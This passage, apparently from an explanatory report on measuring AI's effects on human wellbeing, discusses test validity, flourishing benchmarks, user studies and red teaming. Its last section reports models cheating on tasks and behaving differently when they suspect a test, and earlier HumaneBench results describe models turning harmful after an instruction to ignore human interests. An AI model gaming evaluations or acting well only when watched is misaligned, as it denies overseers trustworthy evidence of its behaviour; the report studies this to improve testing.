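| Conversations with at least one sign | 36 of 200 (18%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
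| Result | Fail | Pass |

The new version passes, but 200 conversations is a small sample. With three failures, its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 4.3%. If the team wanted to be 95% confident that the rate was below 2%, only a version with no failures would pass. Whether to demand that much confidence is a value judgement, much like choosing the margin for error in a risk threshold.

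Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues add in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* that testers should define the context and the metric as carefully as the concept. The team's metric is the share of all conversations that fail. If 20 of the 200 simulated users were teenagers and all three failed conversations involved them, the failure rate would be 1.5% overall but 15% for teenagers.

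### How the test could get it wrong

The test could pass an assistant that fosters dependence. Every test conversation starts with a blank memory, but a real assistant may remember months of conversations and become more affectionate over time. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's chats with AI companions, one participant complained to a companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you". The scoring guide doesn't mention poems, and one poem would do no harm. But an assistant that sent a lonely user a poem every night for three months could pass all 200 conversations.

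It could also fail a good assistant. Suppose the housebound widow says that she no longer sees her friends because the last of them has died. A kind assistant might ask about her friend and listen. Under the guide, this counts as ignoring withdrawal because the assistant didn't encourage her to contact anyone. With enough users like her in the test, the kind assistant would fail and one that recommended a club instead would pass.

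The team could reduce this problem by including conversations in which comfort is the right response. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes a similar test with 100 prompts, 18 for each of five risks such as over-attachment and social isolation, plus ten ordinary technical questions. For each risk, some prompts are designed to provoke a bad response and others express feelings in a healthy way, so an assistant that treats all emotion as a warning sign should do badly. But each conversation has only one round, so the test can't detect affection that builds up over time.

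Counting hours of use would produce more false alarms. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' self-reported behaviour didn't match some current ideas of AI dependence, particularly those based on time. A student who uses an assistant for coursework six hours a day might not miss it during the holidays.

### Seven ways to question a test

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Testers can't check a score against a person's true level of dependence, so they need indirect evidence of validity. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds, which they call lenses.

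| Lens | In plain words | For the dependence test |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the test look reasonable? | Would a counsellor who read the guide agree that it is about dependence? |
| Content validity | Does it cover the important parts of the idea and nothing else? | It leaves out affection that grows over months |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other good measures of the same thing? | Do versions with worse scores have more users who score high on a dependence questionnaire? |
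| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other things? | If the worst scores always go to the friendliest versions, it may only measure friendliness |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results fit what people already know? | An assistant sold as a romantic partner should do worse than one for tax questions |
| Predictive validity | Do the results predict related events outside the test? | Do more users protest when the company retires a version with bad scores? |
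| Consequential validity | What happens because people use the test? | Developers may make the assistant colder towards the widow |

Wallach and colleagues say there is no definite point at which a test becomes valid enough, though the evidence should be stronger when more depends on the result. Evidence from one setting also doesn't automatically apply to another, so a test that works for adults who use an assistant at home needs checking again before a school relies on it.

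### What "meaningful uplift" means

"Uplift" is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. A rule that a model must give novices no "meaningful uplift" in making a weapon leaves out most of what a tester needs to know, even though it sounds strict. To see why with a harmless example, suppose a company promises that its model gives novices no meaningful uplift in making croissants.

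The background concept includes at least three kinds of help: making success more likely, saving time and improving the result. Each could be measured against using a cookbook, a search engine or last year's model. Until someone chooses a kind of help and a baseline, two honest testers can disagree about whether the same model passes.

A team in a hurry might give the model a multiple-choice quiz about pastry. The quiz has face validity because every question is about pastry, but its content validity is poor. A beginner's croissants often go wrong because the butter melts into the dough, and the quiz can't show whether the model would work this out from a beginner's confused description. The team should also check discriminant validity, since a model may do well merely because it is good at quizzes. O'Brien and colleagues found this problem in their biology test, where a model could raise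 its score by picking the longest answer.

A trial with people would be better. Suppose 100 novices bake croissants with only the internet, and another 100 also have the model. If 30 in the first group and 45 in the second make acceptable croissants, the model raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, a relative increase of 50%. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

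The remaining lenses would help the team interpret the result. For convergent validity, it could check whether pastry chefs also rate the model's advice as useful. For hypothesis validity, it could check that professional bakers gain less than novices. Predictive validity is more doubtful, because paid volunteers may give up sooner than someone determined to make croissants. As for consequences, the company might train the model to do badly on the quiz while it still coached bakers well.

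Whether 15 points is "meaningful" still depends on how much risk is tolerable. It hardly matters for croissants, but for a pathogen even two points could be far too many. Whoever has the authority to decide how much risk to tolerate should therefore replace "meaningful" with a number before the trial starts. Testers also can't let volunteers make a real pathogen, so they have to use a safe substitute and argue that help with the substitute predicts help with the real thing.

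### Tests of what models say

Most tests of whether AI helps people flourish examine a model's answers. In October 2025 the MIT Media Lab held a two-day workshop to design better tests, with 80 experts from more than 40 institutions. According to the lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI*, they produced 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity, covering reasoning and agency, curiosity and learning, and emotional and social life. They also wrote scenarios with examples of good and bad model behaviour. The participants worked mostly on definitions, where outsiders can contribute most, but the organisers describe them only as experts.

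An earlier test, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, comes from the technology company Gloo. Gloo's *Flourishing AI* (2025) reports an average score of 60% for 28 models on 1,229 questions covering seven dimensions of flourishing. Gloo's *We Tested 24 AI Models for Human Flourishing. Not One Passed* reports that models scored highest on finances and health, and lowest on faith, meaning and relationships. Gloo concludes that AI is strong at giving information but weak at forming people.

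A simpler explanation for the pattern may be that many questions about money have right answers, whereas a score for faith depends heavily on what the test's makers consider a good answer. Someone who isn't religious might prefer a model that leaves faith out of its advice, and VanderWeele and Teubner's list of six parts of flourishing doesn't include faith as a separate item. The benchmark also scores replies to single messages, which are weak evidence of whether a person's relationships will improve.

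HumaneBench, from the organisation Building Humane Technology, tests how well models' good behaviour holds up. According to Built In, the testers gave 15 models 800 scenarios and judged the responses by eight principles, such as respecting users' attention and fostering healthy relationships. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* reports that the testers ran each model under three conditions. ForkLog says the models behaved acceptably in normal use, but 67% turned harmful after a simple instruction to ignore human interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well under pressure.

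The 67% figure shows how easily an instruction can change a model's disposition. It doesn't show how often users encounter the harmful behaviour, because most users never give such an instruction. Businesses that build products on a model do write its instructions, but they are unlikely to write "ignore human interests". A more realistic test might tell the model to keep people chatting for as long as possible.

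ImpactBench followed from the MIT workshop and is the largest of these tests. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines criteria from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench and the Flourishing AI Benchmark, into 809 metrics, 460 for good behaviours and 349 for harmful ones. Each metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Running these on ten models produced 48,540 conversations of up to six turns.

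In one scenario, a simulated student can't decide between a design course and a programming course, asks the model to choose, and keeps pressing for an answer. The model passes if it invites the student to weigh the courses against their own interests, but not if it only compares the two courses.

Models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, avoiding harm in only 16.3%. For example, one model did the data analysis for a simulated student's psychology paper. Models also encouraged dependence more often with simulated teenagers than with adults.

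These rates don't describe ordinary use. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures and to change tactics when a model resisted, and internal reviewers judged that 71% of the conversations they sampled put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The results are better for comparing models than for estimating how many people come to harm.

AI models also did much of the testing. Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics, Claude Sonnet 5 simulated the users and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations, and all three were among the ten models tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked the judge against human experts, and most of the experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.667, on a scale where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to reveal large differences between models, but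 not to decide whether a model judged to fail 1.5% of the time meets a 2% limit.

### Tests of what happens to people

A model can say all the right things and still leave its users lonelier. To find that out, researchers have to study the users.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing. Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of this association.

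The effect was small. Using the chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the start was associated, through continued use, with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The cause is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen. Someone whose friends moved away might feel worse and turn to a chatbot for company, which would produce the same pattern.

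About 63% of the participants didn't take the second survey, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. The most intensive users and the people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this as far as they could, but no statistical method can fully replace the missing answers.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days, about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that the kind of conversation affected how dependent people became, as did whether they used text, a neutral voice or an engaging one. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent. Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, they can attribute differences between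 the groups to the conditions. But each person talked for only about two hours and twenty minutes in total, and a heavy user might spend that long in one evening.

Companies can also look for signs of dependence in real conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 150,000 per 100 million, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This method misses users who depend on the assistant but never type anything that reveals it.

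The team could test the chat assistant with the scored conversations before release because they are quick and cheap. After release, the team could give two versions of the assistant to randomly chosen groups for several months, then survey the users and, with their consent, their families. If the version with better test scores didn't lead to less dependence, the team would know the test needed changing.

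### Asking affected people to find the failures

In participatory red teaming, the people a model's failures would affect, rather than the usual specialists, look for its weaknesses. The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where more than 2,000 people tried to make eight language models fail. It showed that red teaming doesn't have to be limited to a small team. But most participants took part because they were already at the conference, which is a poor way to find the people a model is most likely to harm.

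The team testing the assistant could recruit former heavy users and their relatives, and ask them to make it behave in the ways that had kept the users coming back. One of them would probably think of the nightly poems. The team could then add growing affection to its definition and write longer test conversations to look for it. It should pay these people, warn them what they might encounter and let them stop at any time, since the work may remind them of a bad period in their lives.

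Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, because the participants are trying to cause it. Participants also can't look for a harm they have never noticed. Red teaming suits some hazards much better than others. A family that has lived with someone's dependence knows things that the engineers don't. But the likely victims of a pathogen have no special knowledge of how a model might help someone make it, and an open search for such help would itself be dangerous.

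ImpactBench also lets affected communities submit their own criteria. They don't need to know how to build a benchmark, but each submission needs a justification, such as published research. A father whose daughter stopped seeing her friends has only his own account of it. To include people like him, the organisers could pair them with researchers who can look for the evidence.

### Standards inherited from old datasets

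Testers often reuse examples that someone else collected. This saves work and makes results easier to compare, but testers also inherit the collector's decisions about what counts as harmful. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, July 2026) reviews 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. One group of 32 papers treated this mainly as a safety problem. Their standards often came from existing datasets, and researchers hadn't systematically checked whether those standards were valid or suited the people the model was for.

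Suppose an old dataset lists swearing as harmful because it was made for a public chatbot. A developer who reuses the list for a speech device will get a better safety score by stopping the user from swearing. An old list may also leave out newer harms, such as an assistant that uses its memory of a person to keep them talking.

Dönmez and Falenska also found that "underspecified" was the most common label for the papers' goals. Their review covered only English-language papers from one research archive, so it doesn't show how companies choose their private tests. Anyone who publishes a dataset could help by also publishing the definition behind it, who agreed to that definition, and which users they had in mind. A later developer could then see that the dependence test was written for lonely adults and shouldn't be used unchanged for children.

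### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks someone is testing it. Testers sometimes learn of a model's suspicions because it mentions them in the reasoning it writes before acting. This evidence may become less useful. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If models stop writing down their suspicions, testers will find it harder to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it thinks it is being tested.

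A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work for OpenAI, on long tasks where the model met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a great deal. Whether they rose or fell depended on whether the stated purpose was true. A model that thinks a dependence test is about friendliness might therefore be more affectionate in the test than with a real user.

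An informal experiment suggests that some models now respond strongly to a brief hint that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of AI agents, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This needn't conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the line also hinted at what the test was measuring. peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment and calls it very tentative.

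Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI researchers take past conversations, remove details that identify the users, and have a new model write the next reply. OpenAI has also tried this with roughly 100,000 public conversations. It graded the replies of five of its models for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, then compared the rates with its best estimates from real use. This comparison directly checks the test's predictive validity, which has been done for few tests of flourishing.

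The method would help with the chat assistant, because the team could start from a real conversation in its third month instead of an invented one with a blank memory. But the user's later messages replied to the old version, so the team could judge only the new version's next answer, not whether the user would have found it easier to leave. The most useful conversations would also be among the most private, which is a good reason to ask users for permission first.
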